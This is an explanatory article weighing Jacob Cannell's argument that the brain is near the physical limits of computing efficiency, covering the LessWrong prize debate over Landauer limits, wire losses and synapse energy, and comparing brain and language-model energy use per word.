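# Does the choice of hardware change how the transition to advanced AI turns out, and does software or hardware efficiency matter more?

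## What is the claim that neither clever hardware nor clever software matters much?

AI systems improve when chip designers build hardware that does more arithmetic per joule or per dollar, and when researchers write software that gets more useful work out of the same arithmetic. Most large AI systems run on graphics chips (GPUs), which keep most of their data in memory separate from the circuits that compute. Neuromorphic chips, a rival design, work more like a brain, storing the strengths of their connections in the same place where they compute with them.

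People who think about the long-run effects of AI have asked whether it matters if clever hardware or clever software gets machines to human ability and beyond. In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who was then writing software to simulate neural networks, argued in one sentence that it may hardly matter. The sentence comes from the comments under Kaj_Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about getting AI systems to form the same concepts as people.

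Cannell and another commenter, the computer engineer Wei Dai, were discussing how human supervisors could teach values to an AI that thinks much faster than they do, and the discussion turned to chips. Wei Dai thought neuromorphic chips would beat graphics chips on cost once manufacturers made them with equally modern methods, and that the choice between the two "could have a large impact on how the Singularity turns out". (The singularity is a supposed period in which AI overtakes human ability and change becomes too fast to predict.) Cannell replied that he did not know how much the choice affected outcomes. He thought the brain was "probably near or on the pareto surface for statistical inference energy efficiency", and that machines would probably get close to that surface in the near future, whether through clever hardware or clever software.

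One sentence in a comment thread is weak support for this claim, and Cannell hedged every part of that sentence. He agreed with Wei Dai that neuromorphic hardware would probably beat graphics chips on cost in the long term, but he doubted that the winner would make much difference.

### Two premises and a final step

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. First premise: the brain is on or near the Pareto frontier for the energy efficiency of statistical inference. (A Pareto frontier is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another.)
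2. Second premise: machines will soon come close to that frontier, by better hardware or by better software.
3. Final step: the choice of hardware or software route therefore hardly affects outcomes.

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions and predictions from data. Engineers often use "inference" to mean running a finished model, but elsewhere in the thread Cannell treated fitting a model to data as inference too, so his claim covers both learning and running the model.

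A small piece of bookkeeping makes the argument easier to test:

**energy per task = joules per operation × operations per task**

The energy a machine uses to answer a question is the number of operations, which better software lowers, multiplied by the joules per operation, which better hardware lowers. In an invented example, a person spends ten seconds on a question, and the brain, at about 20 watts, uses 200 joules. A machine answers the same question with 1e16 operations (a 1 followed by 16 zeros) at 1e-12 joules each, so it uses 10,000 joules, fifty times as much. Engineers could bring the machine down to 200 joules with chips that use a fiftieth of the energy per operation, with a program that needs a fiftieth of the operations, or with a fivefold gain in one and a tenfold gain in the other. Cannell claims that the product of the two has a minimum close to the brain's value.

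The equation is true by definition, but the floor is an empirical claim, and a strong one, because it covers both the energy used per operation and the number of operations. Physics limits how little energy a conventional computer can use per operation, and *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) uses such limits to argue that the brain's components are close to the best possible. No comparable law sets a minimum number of operations for recognising a face or learning a language. The first premise therefore holds only if the brain has both energy-efficient components and a method of learning that nobody can much improve on.

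People in the 2015 thread already disagreed about the learning method. Cannell guessed that the brain uses something better than stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts a model's connections slightly after each small batch of examples. He pointed out that this kind of training spends the same effort on every example, while the brain seems to concentrate on what is new or difficult. A commenter called Houshalter guessed the opposite, and would have been very surprised if the brain were even half as efficient, since neurons are noisy and a person cannot go through the same data many times.

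By 2022 Cannell had a better argument. Evolution and AI engineering search in very different ways but seem to have arrived at similar circuits, most clearly in vision, and he took this as a sign that the circuits are near-optimal. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* replied that brains and artificial networks could still both be inefficient by orders of magnitude. That objection is hard to dismiss, since two different searches may arrive at similar circuits and both miss better ones.

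The first premise also covers less than the word "brain" suggests. Kaj_Sotala expected the brain to be poor at evolutionarily recent tasks, such as abstract mathematics, and Cannell later conceded that there is quite a strong case that it is inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers. Cannell's essay also leaves out the methods that people learn and pass on, including those used to discover new physics or design new AI algorithms. Much of what software could improve may lie in these methods.

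On the second premise, Cannell did not say when the near future is or how close counts as close. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimated that graphics chips, given software nobody had yet written, could run brain-sized agents at about a kilowatt each, a hundred times the 10 watts he allows for the brain. He wrote that closing the rest of the gap would probably take brain-like hardware as well as brain-like software. This is hard to reconcile with his 2015 sentence, because if only neuromorphic hardware can deliver the last factor of a hundred, clever software on a graphics chip cannot substitute for it.

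The argument depends most on its final step, which was defended least. Even if both premises are true, the choice of route could still affect outcomes unless energy per task decides them, or everything else that decides them is the same on either route. Wei Dai was worried about the speed and cost of the first human-level machines, but Cannell's reply was about energy. One reader of the 2022 essay made the same objection by pointing out that birds fly far per calorie, but jet fuel is cheap, and a traveller who wants to cross the Atlantic quickly does not care about calories.

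On Cannell's own view, the brain's efficiency, the subject of the first premise, strongly affects how the transition goes, even if the choice between hardware and software matters little. If the brain fell short of the practical physical limits by a factor of a million, chips could keep improving a millionfold after machines had matched it, and an AI working on its own design might make those two decades' worth of progress in much less time. If the brain is already near the limits, machines will have used up most of the available gains by the time they match it, and the change will be slower.

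### What a place on the frontier means

Three invented chips show what a Pareto frontier does and does not rule out. All three do the same task.

| Chip | Energy per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 joules | 10 seconds |
| B | 40 joules | 1 second |
| C | 50 joules | 5 seconds |

Chip C is off the frontier because B is faster and uses less energy. A and B are both on it, even though B uses four times as much energy as A, because B is faster than A and no other chip matches B's speed with less energy. Choosing between A and B therefore means trading speed against energy use.

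Being on the frontier therefore doesn't guarantee the lowest possible energy use. That depends on which other measures the frontier includes, and in 2015 Cannell named only energy. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the later essay as placing the brain on a frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a machine can move data in and out of memory). Cannell himself concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts, a size that lets it shed its heat, and a lifetime's experience of about ten billion moments of perception. "Conventional" excludes quantum computers and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so escapes one of the physical limits on energy use.

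On this reading, the minimum energy per task applies to machines with roughly the brain's speed and memory. If the brain is like chip A, energy-efficient and slow, the first premise easily allows something like chip B.

### Efficiency, quantity and the cost of training

Efficiency is a ratio, so a floor under it doesn't limit how many chips companies build. Cannell estimates that the graphics chips Nvidia produced in 2021 had as much raw computing power in total as about five million brains, more than the 3.6 million babies born in the United States that year. He also calculated that the world could power billions of brain-sized agents at a kilowatt each without dramatically raising its power production, and that the number could reach a trillion at 10 watts each. Both outcomes are consistent with the first premise. Which one occurs depends on how far the second premise has come true and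 on how much money and electricity people decide to spend. The difference between billions of agents and a trillion is large, so the timing of that last hundredfold gain in efficiency could affect outcomes even if every route eventually reaches the same floor.

The energy equation also covers two different bills, one for training a model and one for running it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a picture. It needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training it took about 1e19, a billion times more. The full cost of an image is then the cost of running the model once plus a share of the training cost:

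**energy per image = running energy + training energy ÷ number of images**

On the same hardware, the two parts become equal after a billion images. Beyond that, running the model dominates.

A company that has trained one model can copy it for almost nothing, but each person has to learn from the beginning. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. A machine could use far more energy than that to learn and still use less per task than a brain, if enough people use it to spread the training energy over many tasks.

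### The brain in numbers

Bond University gives the brain's energy use as about 0.3 kilowatt-hours a day, or 12 to 13 watts. The brain accounts for about 20 percent of the body's energy consumption but only 2 percent of its weight. Cannell uses 10 watts and Carlsmith uses the more common figure of 20, but a factor of two matters little in an argument about orders of magnitude.

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which send electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another through between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. Working out how much computing this amounts to is much harder than counting cells. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s (operations per second) would be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task.

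Carlsmith put most weight on counting what the brain's parts do. Neurons fire on average perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, a low rate that the brain's energy supply helps to explain. Multiplied by the number of synapses, this gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arrival changes the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition, so the same range serves as an estimate in FLOP/s. In real synapses, the effect of a spike changes over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for that alone. Learning requires computation too. Carlsmith's full range therefore runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and the top end allows a hundred operations per spike even at the highest spike count.

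Carlsmith checked this against other methods, including one that scales up from artificial systems that do part of the brain's work, such as recognising images, and one that uses the physics of erasing information to estimate an upper limit. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at under 10 percent.

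Carlsmith compares his project to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but not how few a better engineer could use. His estimate therefore does not directly support the first premise, which is about the minimum. One of his advisers, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, did expect that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and take up most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

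Cannell thinks Carlsmith's range is too wide. In a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, he accepts Carlsmith's middle estimate as reasonable but blames "too many poorly informed estimates" for the spread. He argues that neuroscientists know the number of synapses fairly well, that the average firing rate is about 0.5 per second, and that each synaptic event is worth one to ten low-precision operations. With the 2e14 synapses he assumes elsewhere in the essay, that comes to between 1e14 and 1e15 operations per second. He adds that physical limits exclude much higher figures, and that Carlsmith overlooked the energy needed to move signals along the brain's wiring.

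Cannell may well be right about the middle of the range. But his narrow band depends on a handful of operations capturing everything useful a synapse does, which counting synapses can't establish. The worm *C. elegans* gives some support to Carlsmith's caution. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 there was still no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

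The dispute affects the energy equation because dividing the brain's twenty watts by Carlsmith's range gives anywhere from 2e-12 to 2e-16 joules per operation. Researchers know the brain's total energy use to within a factor of about two, but the split between joules per operation and number of operations is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. That uncertainty affects any comparison of brains and chips in operations per joule, but not one in joules per finished task.

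## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computing?

If the brain performs 1e14 operations a second, each one uses about a hundred times as much energy as Cannell's estimate of the practical minimum, and about 4 million times as much as thermodynamics strictly requires for the same arithmetic. Much of the dispute over Cannell's 2022 essay is about which minimum to compare the brain with.

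### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer cannot erase a bit without releasing a minimum amount of heat, now called the Landauer limit, as Physics World explains. A bit can be represented by a particle in a box with a wall down the middle, where the left side stands for 0 and the right side for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle on the left, wherever it was before.

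1. Before the erasure the particle could be on either side, so the computer has two possible states. Afterwards it has only one.
2. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different pasts cannot lead to exactly the same present. The information about where the particle started must therefore have gone into the surroundings, which now have at least twice as many possible states.
3. Entropy measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the number adds k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69.
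4. Heat that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by the heat divided by T. That increase must be at least k × ln 2.

**heat per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2**

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9e-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt, 1.6e-19 joules.) At this limit, one joule could erase 3.5e20 bits. The heat is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement, in which physicists used a laser to make two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead and tracked it as it moved between them.

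Cooling the computer doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, but running the refrigerator that removes the heat uses up the energy saved.

### How much a reliable bit costs

Cannell accepts Landauer's result but thinks no useful computer can run at the limit. In *Brain Efficiency* he argues that the bare minimum applies only to a bit that has unlimited time to settle, or to one that ends up wrong half the time. Heat constantly jostles the parts of a computer, so each bit needs an energy barrier between its 0 and its 1. The higher the barrier, the rarer the accidental flips:

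**chance of an accidental flip ≈ e^(−barrier ÷ kT)**

At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about one time in fifty, and a barrier of 1 electronvolt about one time in 1e17. A chip with billions of transistors, switching up to a billion times a second, needs an error rate much closer to the second. Ordinary chips turn the whole barrier energy into heat with each switch, so Cannell takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt as the energy actually used per bit. That is between 6 and 56 times the Landauer limit.

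*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) objects that a machine can recover most of the barrier energy. The barrier has to be high only while the computer is using the bit. Once the bit is due for erasure, it doesn't matter whether heat flips it, so the machine can lower the barrier first and then push the particle gently to the 0 side.

DaemonicSigil simulated this in a follow-up post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). Landauer's own scheme, which forces the particle over a high barrier, used about 20 kT of energy per bit. The gentler method used 0.81 kT, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT, with an error rate of 1e-15. However, it took almost nine times as long as erasing a bit that had no barrier to begin with.

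Cannell replied that whatever raises and lowers the barrier is itself made of particles, which also need reliable control. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way every time, so its movement carries no information to erase.

Both had cited Mike Frank, who researches reversible computing, and he later commented on the post. Frank wrote that the remarks Cannell had quoted were about conventional designs that throw away the signal energy. More elaborate methods can in theory get closer to the Landauer limit, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. Cannell's figure of up to 1 electronvolt is therefore a reasonable estimate of the energy an ordinary chip uses per bit, but physics doesn't require that much.

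### Do wires have a minimum cost?

Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, so moving bits may cost more than switching them. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at these energies. Each tile copies the bit from its neighbour and overwrites the bit it held before. Overwriting erases, so a bit costs 0.1 to 1 electronvolt for every nanometre it travels, or roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre. (A femtojoule is 1e-15 joules.)

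For the brain, Cannell assumes that the wiring carries 10 bits a second. At the reliable end of his range, this takes about one watt, which implies about a million kilometres of nerve fibre. Published estimates of the power the brain uses for signalling are within about a factor of ten of one watt. The model's estimates are also close to the measured energy use of wires on chips, and Cannell relies heavily on this agreement.

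In April 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He invited readers to check the technical claims in Cannell's essay because he was impressed by the analysis but couldn't judge it himself. The wires became the main subject of the contest.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, was one of those who replied, and he later set out his case at length in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023). He agrees with DaemonicSigil that there is no minimum energy needed to move a bit. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy.

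Byrnes also rejects treating a wire as a row of tiles that each hold a bit. If a wire on a chip is a tenth of a millimetre long and the voltage at one end takes a tenth of a nanosecond to rise, an electrical signal could cross the wire many times during the rise. The voltage therefore rises along the whole wire at once, so neighbouring tiles never hold different bits and there is nothing to overwrite.

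According to Byrnes, most of the energy used to send a signal goes into charging the wire, and this energy grows with the square of the voltage. About 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a clear signal, but an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chip designers use the same voltage for wires and transistors. The wires therefore run at about 700 times the voltage they need and use about half a million times the energy.

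This also suggests why the tile model fits real chips. Thermal noise determines both the voltage a transistor needs and the bit energies in Cannell's model, so the two calculations give similar numbers for different reasons. Byrnes admits that the match is a remarkable coincidence. One contest participant found it too good to be a coincidence, but even he suspected that something other than tiles explained it.

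A more direct test came from spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics. He calculated the losses in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, in which a metal sheath surrounds a central wire. Out of 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts arrive at the far end and 906 milliwatts turn into heat. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel allows the cable to carry about 160 billion bits a second, which gives:

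**0.906 watts ÷ 160 billion bits per second ÷ 100,000 millimetres ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre**

This is less than 1/150 of the low end of Cannell's range. Cannell replied that he had been writing about the wires inside chips and had never claimed a minimum for every kind of cable, and that real coaxial links use 1 to 5 femtojoules. The physicist pointed out that those figures include the powered electronics at each end.

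Earlier in the prize thread, Cannell had promised to change his mind if anyone found an ordinary wire that measurably used less than about 2 femtojoules. The cable doesn't strictly meet his condition, because its energy use was calculated rather than measured. But the calculation relies only on textbook formulas and the maker's figure for signal loss, and Cannell's own attempt to model such a cable also gave a lower energy figure than real devices use.

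The tile model is therefore not a physical limit, but it is a decent rule of thumb for wires that run at a transistor's voltage. To beat it on a chip, engineers would have to do something difficult, such as put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor or replace transistors with switches that work at a millivolt. Byrnes believes the physics of several such ideas is sound, and some have worked in the laboratory, but he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for a commercial version.

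Light and superconductors can also carry bits without using more energy for each nanometre travelled. Cannell considers optical parts too bulky for the short wires inside a chip, and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. His dismissal of superconductors surprised DaemonicSigil, since some already work at liquid-nitrogen temperature. DaemonicSigil also thought that Cannell was no longer arguing from thermodynamics at this point and was betting that future inventors would fail.

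### What does a synapse do for its energy?

Cannell treats each event at a synapse as multiplying the incoming signal by the connection's strength. He assumes that the more precise synapses do this about as accurately as 8-bit arithmetic, which can distinguish 256 levels. The brain's multiplication is analog, with the value represented by the number of charged particles that move. That number varies randomly by roughly its own square root, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 256 × 256, or 65,000, particles. Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6e-15 joules.

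The result is sensitive to the assumed precision, because removing one bit cuts the number of particles by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, at about 5 bits. A 5-bit multiplication would need a 64th of the energy of an 8-bit one. But Cannell argues that average energy use falls much less than the average precision suggests, because the most precise synapses use most of the energy. He also notes that artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well.

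Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the conclusion failed a basic sanity check. A single spike releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell membrane. The cell then has to pump them back, and none of these steps is thermodynamically reversible. Yudkowsky could not see how such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit.

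Cannell replied that the particles are needed, because an analog device gets its precision from their number. He added that a synapse stores its own strength and adjusts it during learning. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do all this. The number of ions that cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event is close to the 100,000 he had calculated.

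That is a good answer if the brain needs analog multiplication at this precision, but DaemonicSigil questioned whether it does. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits, which takes less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts. This figure assumes that the machine loses no energy in the intermediate steps. No conventional chip could come close to it, because an ordinary digital multiplier loses energy every time one of its transistors switches.

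Another participant thought Cannell had confused the work needed to simulate a synapse with the work a synapse does. Simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 1e15 operations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas performs them. Cannell called this a question about software, since it concerns how well the brain uses its operations. His calculation is about the joules per operation in the energy equation, so it cannot show that thinking requires so many operations.

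### A hundred times or four million times?

At 20 watts and 1e14 operations a second, the brain uses 2e-13 joules for each operation. At 1e15 operations a second, the top of Cannell's range, it uses a tenth of that. The table compares both figures with the two minimums for an 8-bit multiplication.

| Minimum for one 8-bit multiplication | Joules | Brain's energy use at 1e14 operations a second | Brain's energy use at 1e15 operations a second |
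|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's practical minimum, analog | 1.6e-15 | about 100 times the minimum | about 10 times the minimum |
| Landauer cost, digital | 5e-20 | about 4 million times the minimum | about 400,000 times the minimum |

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) quotes and criticizes a passage in which Yudkowsky put the gap at about half a million. The passage gives no calculation, but the number is close to the table's 400,000. Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth". Yet the two could agree on everything the brain does and still get answers that differ by a factor of 40,000, just because they compare it with different machines.

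Cannell's conclusion that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size also depends on his minimum power for wiring. On his figures, 1e14 multiplications a second need at least 0.16 watts and the wiring needs about 1 watt, for a total of about a ninth of the 10 watts he allows for the brain. If Byrnes is right that wires have no such minimum, the brain uses about 60 times the 0.16 watts it needs. But if the synapses do 1e15 multiplications a second, they alone need at least 1.6 watts, so the brain is within a factor of ten of the limit even without a minimum for wiring.

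The answer can be almost anything, depending on how much computation the brain is assumed to do. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. It assumes 6.24e18 high-precision operations a second, more than 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and calculates that erasing the bits involved would take at least 2.4 watts. For 1e14 8-bit multiplications a second, the same formula gives about 5 millionths of a watt.

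The paper's energy budget is also doubtful. It assigns about 3 of the brain's 15 to 20 watts to computing and communication, about 9 to keeping warm, and the rest to metabolism and other upkeep. But nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat, including the energy used for computing, so keeping warm is hardly a separate use of energy.

Cannell's phrase "given its size" matters because a smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy. He thinks the brain may be a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a machine of any size, but that a smaller brain would be hard to cool. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power output would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A critic objected that his formula assumes that heat escapes only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and fans or liquids cool chips. Cannell agreed that the figure was for a brain without cooling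 and said it was not one of his core claims. He still expects heat to limit dense three-dimensional machines, because the number of computing parts grows with a machine's volume, while its ability to lose heat grows only with its surface area.

Cannell's main reply to all these critics is that he was writing about conventional, irreversible computers, the only kind that people know how to build. When a reader complained that he often omitted this qualification, he agreed to be more careful about including it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, a paper from February 2026, partly supports both sides. It describes the Landauer limit as a conceptual yardstick far beyond current hardware, and argues that efficiency comparisons mean little unless people state exactly what they are counting.

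In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel awarded 150 dollars each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who had pressed both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. Cannell paid part of the prize money. The prizes were for new technical arguments, correct or not, so they don't show who was right. But Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, said he had become "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design sensible.

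### How much can ordinary chips still improve?

The physical limits of conventional chips provide a separate check on Cannell's practical minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient chips could become using CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors.

They started with the transistors. Switching one reliably takes at least 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules, and a simple operation on 4-bit numbers requires switching between 30 and 3,000 of them. Together, these figures imply a maximum between 3e14 and 1e18 operations per joule. They then added the energy lost in wires and through leaking current. For the wires they used the ordinary formula based on capacitance and voltage, as Byrnes does, and they noted that the capacitance of a given length of wire has barely improved in one or two decades.

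Their central estimate is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take until the mid-2040s. Cannell thought the graphics chips of 2021 were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, but he expected a further gain of less than one order of magnitude.

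Ho and colleagues' limit works out to 2.1e-16 joules for a 4-bit operation. The transistor count of a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication might take four times as much energy, or 8.5e-16 joules. That is within a factor of two of Cannell's 1.6e-15, which he reached by a different method, counting particles in an analog device. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimates for chips are uncertain by more than a factor of ten, but it makes his practical minimum more credible.

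This measure gives less support to the claim that the brain is already at the physical limit. The brain uses about 240 times the minimum energy if it performs 1e14 operations a second, and about 24 times if it performs 1e15. The comparison somewhat understates the brain's efficiency, because a synapse also stores and updates its own strength, which a bare multiplication does not. Even so, the gap is better described as one to two orders of magnitude than as one order of magnitude.

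A chip that multiplies efficiently can still waste energy fetching the numbers. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip uses about 1e-11 joules to read one 8-bit value from its main memory, thousands of times his estimate of the minimum energy needed for the multiplication. Reading 1e14 of these values a second would take about a kilowatt. The brain avoids most of this energy use by storing each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it, and a graphics chip can reduce it by using each value many times before fetching the next. Either approach can save a great deal of energy without bringing the arithmetic closer to a physical limit.

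The gap between today's computing and the Landauer limit is far greater than the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues consider possible. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts today's scientific computing about twelve orders of magnitude from that limit. This comparison is rough because a single arithmetic operation involves many operations on bits. The paper leaves open how much of the gap engineers can close.

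### Computing without erasing

Machines that erase bits in the ordinary way cannot close most of the remaining gap. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the alternative, reversible computing, to Charles Bennett's work in 1973. A reversible computer keeps enough information at each step to undo that step. It can work out an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation in reverse to clear its working memory without erasing anything. In principle, the only unavoidable heat comes from the few bits it eventually erases. This takes extra memory and time, and researchers have spent decades studying how to trade one for the other.

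Cannell doubts that reversible machines will be practical at room temperature. An ordinary chip restores its signals to full strength at every step and loses the noise as heat. A reversible machine can't do this without dissipating energy, so small errors build up until it has to correct them, which requires erasing bits. He also expects reversible machines to be larger or slower. In 2023 he described the field as roughly one researcher and some graduate students.

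The researcher he meant was Frank, who is more hopeful but largely agrees about how much is left to do. In his comment under *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Frank wrote that reversible computing could in theory save more energy than any better way of erasing bits. He also warned that it has its own overheads, that only detailed analysis of concrete mechanisms can show whether the savings are real, and that nobody has yet proved any of these ideas truly practical.

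## Do machines still use more energy than the brain for the same work?

Machines already use less energy than the brain for some work. A language model on a modern data-centre chip that answers hundreds of people at once can produce a word with about a twentieth of the energy a speaking person's brain uses. This advantage disappears when the chip serves only one person. For the long tasks that people now give to AI agents, there are only rough estimates of how much energy the leading models use.

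Comparing energy per finished task avoids the dispute over how many operations the brain performs, but it raises other difficulties, mainly about what to count as part of the task.

### Energy per word and per operation

People speak at about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute, or 6 joules per word. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compared this figure with public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips. Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the comparison counted each word as two tokens. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain.

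Olin-Ammentorp also compared operations per joule, counting one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse, as Carlsmith's simplest model does. At 0.7 spikes a second per neuron, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, depending on the number of synapses. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fall below even the lower figure, though some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. If current trends continue, the gap could close within about a decade.

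The brain therefore still uses less energy per operation than most chips, but more energy per word than the language models. The models use less per word because they need far fewer operations and because the chips spread one large use of energy across many users.

### Sharing the cost of reading the model

A graphics chip has to read a model's connection strengths from memory again for each new token. If the chip produces the next token for many users at the same time, one reading serves them all. Engineers call this batching, and Olin-Ammentorp describes its effect with a simple formula:

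**E(b) = (m × b + k) ÷ b**

Here E(b) is the energy per token, b is the number of users in the batch, m is the energy each user's token adds, and k is the energy the whole batch shares, mostly for reading the model.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy used by Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion connections, running on one Nvidia B200 chip. In ordinary conversation, the model used 0.209 joules per token with a batch of 128 and 0.151 joules per token with a batch of 512.

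1. The formula gives m + k ÷ 128 = 0.209 and m + k ÷ 512 = 0.151.
2. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves k × (1/128 − 1/512) = 0.058, so k is about 9.9 joules.
3. Putting k back into either equation gives an m of about 0.13 joules.

At two tokens per word, a word takes 0.42 joules in the smaller batch and 0.30 joules in the larger one. With a single user, the formula gives about 10 joules per token, or 20 joules per word, more than three times the brain's figure. Four users would be enough to bring the chip's energy use per word below the brain's.

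Two measurements can't test a formula with two unknowns, and a single user is far from a batch of 128, but direct measurements give similar results. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran several models on a server with eight chips, one request at a time. The models used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, or 20 to 66 joules per word. On average, they used 6.6 times as much energy per token as when the server was full.

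A language model running small batches uses close to the same energy as the brain for the same work. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) compiles figures showing that a model with about 65 billion connections uses 3.5 joules per token, or 7 joules per word, in a batch of eight. Storing the connection strengths as 4-bit numbers cuts this to about 1.2 joules per token.

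The brain uses 6 joules per word while serving one person, without making that person wait for a batch to fill. A household robot working alone has no other machine's computations to batch with its own. The first premise could therefore be roughly right for a machine that works alone but wrong for a busy data centre.

### Fewer operations, each at a higher price

The number of operations explains the rest. A common rule of thumb is that a model of this type needs two operations per connection for each token. For Qwen 3 32B, that is 64 billion operations per token, or about 130 billion per word. The brain performs about 21 trillion operations per word, at 6 joules per word and 3.5 trillion operations per joule.

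| | Operations per word | Joules per operation | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking brain | 2.1e13 | 2.9e-13 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 32B, batch of 512 | 1.3e11 | 2.4e-12 | 0.30 |

Each of the model's operations uses about eight times as much energy as one of the brain's, but the model performs about 160 times fewer operations per word. If the brain has 1e15 synapses instead of 1e14, the two ratios rise to about 80 and 1,600, but the energy per word stays the same.

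This is a problem for the first premise. The chip is worse per operation, as Cannell would expect, but the software more than makes up for it. One defence is that the brain's operations also do things the language model can't. A person talking is also seeing, balancing and remembering the conversation for next week, and may be saying something better than the model would. How well this defence works depends on the task, so tasks with a checkable answer are a better test than producing words.

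### Does the model matter more than the chip?

Yang and Armour measured both energy use and test scores for 86 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The seven standard tests covered knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, following instructions and using software tools. The six hardware platforms ranged from a gaming card to the eight-chip server. Yang and Armour kept the chips fully loaded and read the energy use from built-in sensors.

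Many of the models can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, and Yang and Armour treated these two modes as separate setups. Only 21 of the 82 setups in the main comparison were on the Pareto frontier for score and energy. For the others, switching to the lowest-energy setup with an equal or better score would have cut energy use by a median factor of 2.6 to 4.8, depending on the models' size class.

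The largest saving was a factor of 27. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B reasoned before answering, scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours on the study's measure. Google's Gemma 4 26B answered directly, scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

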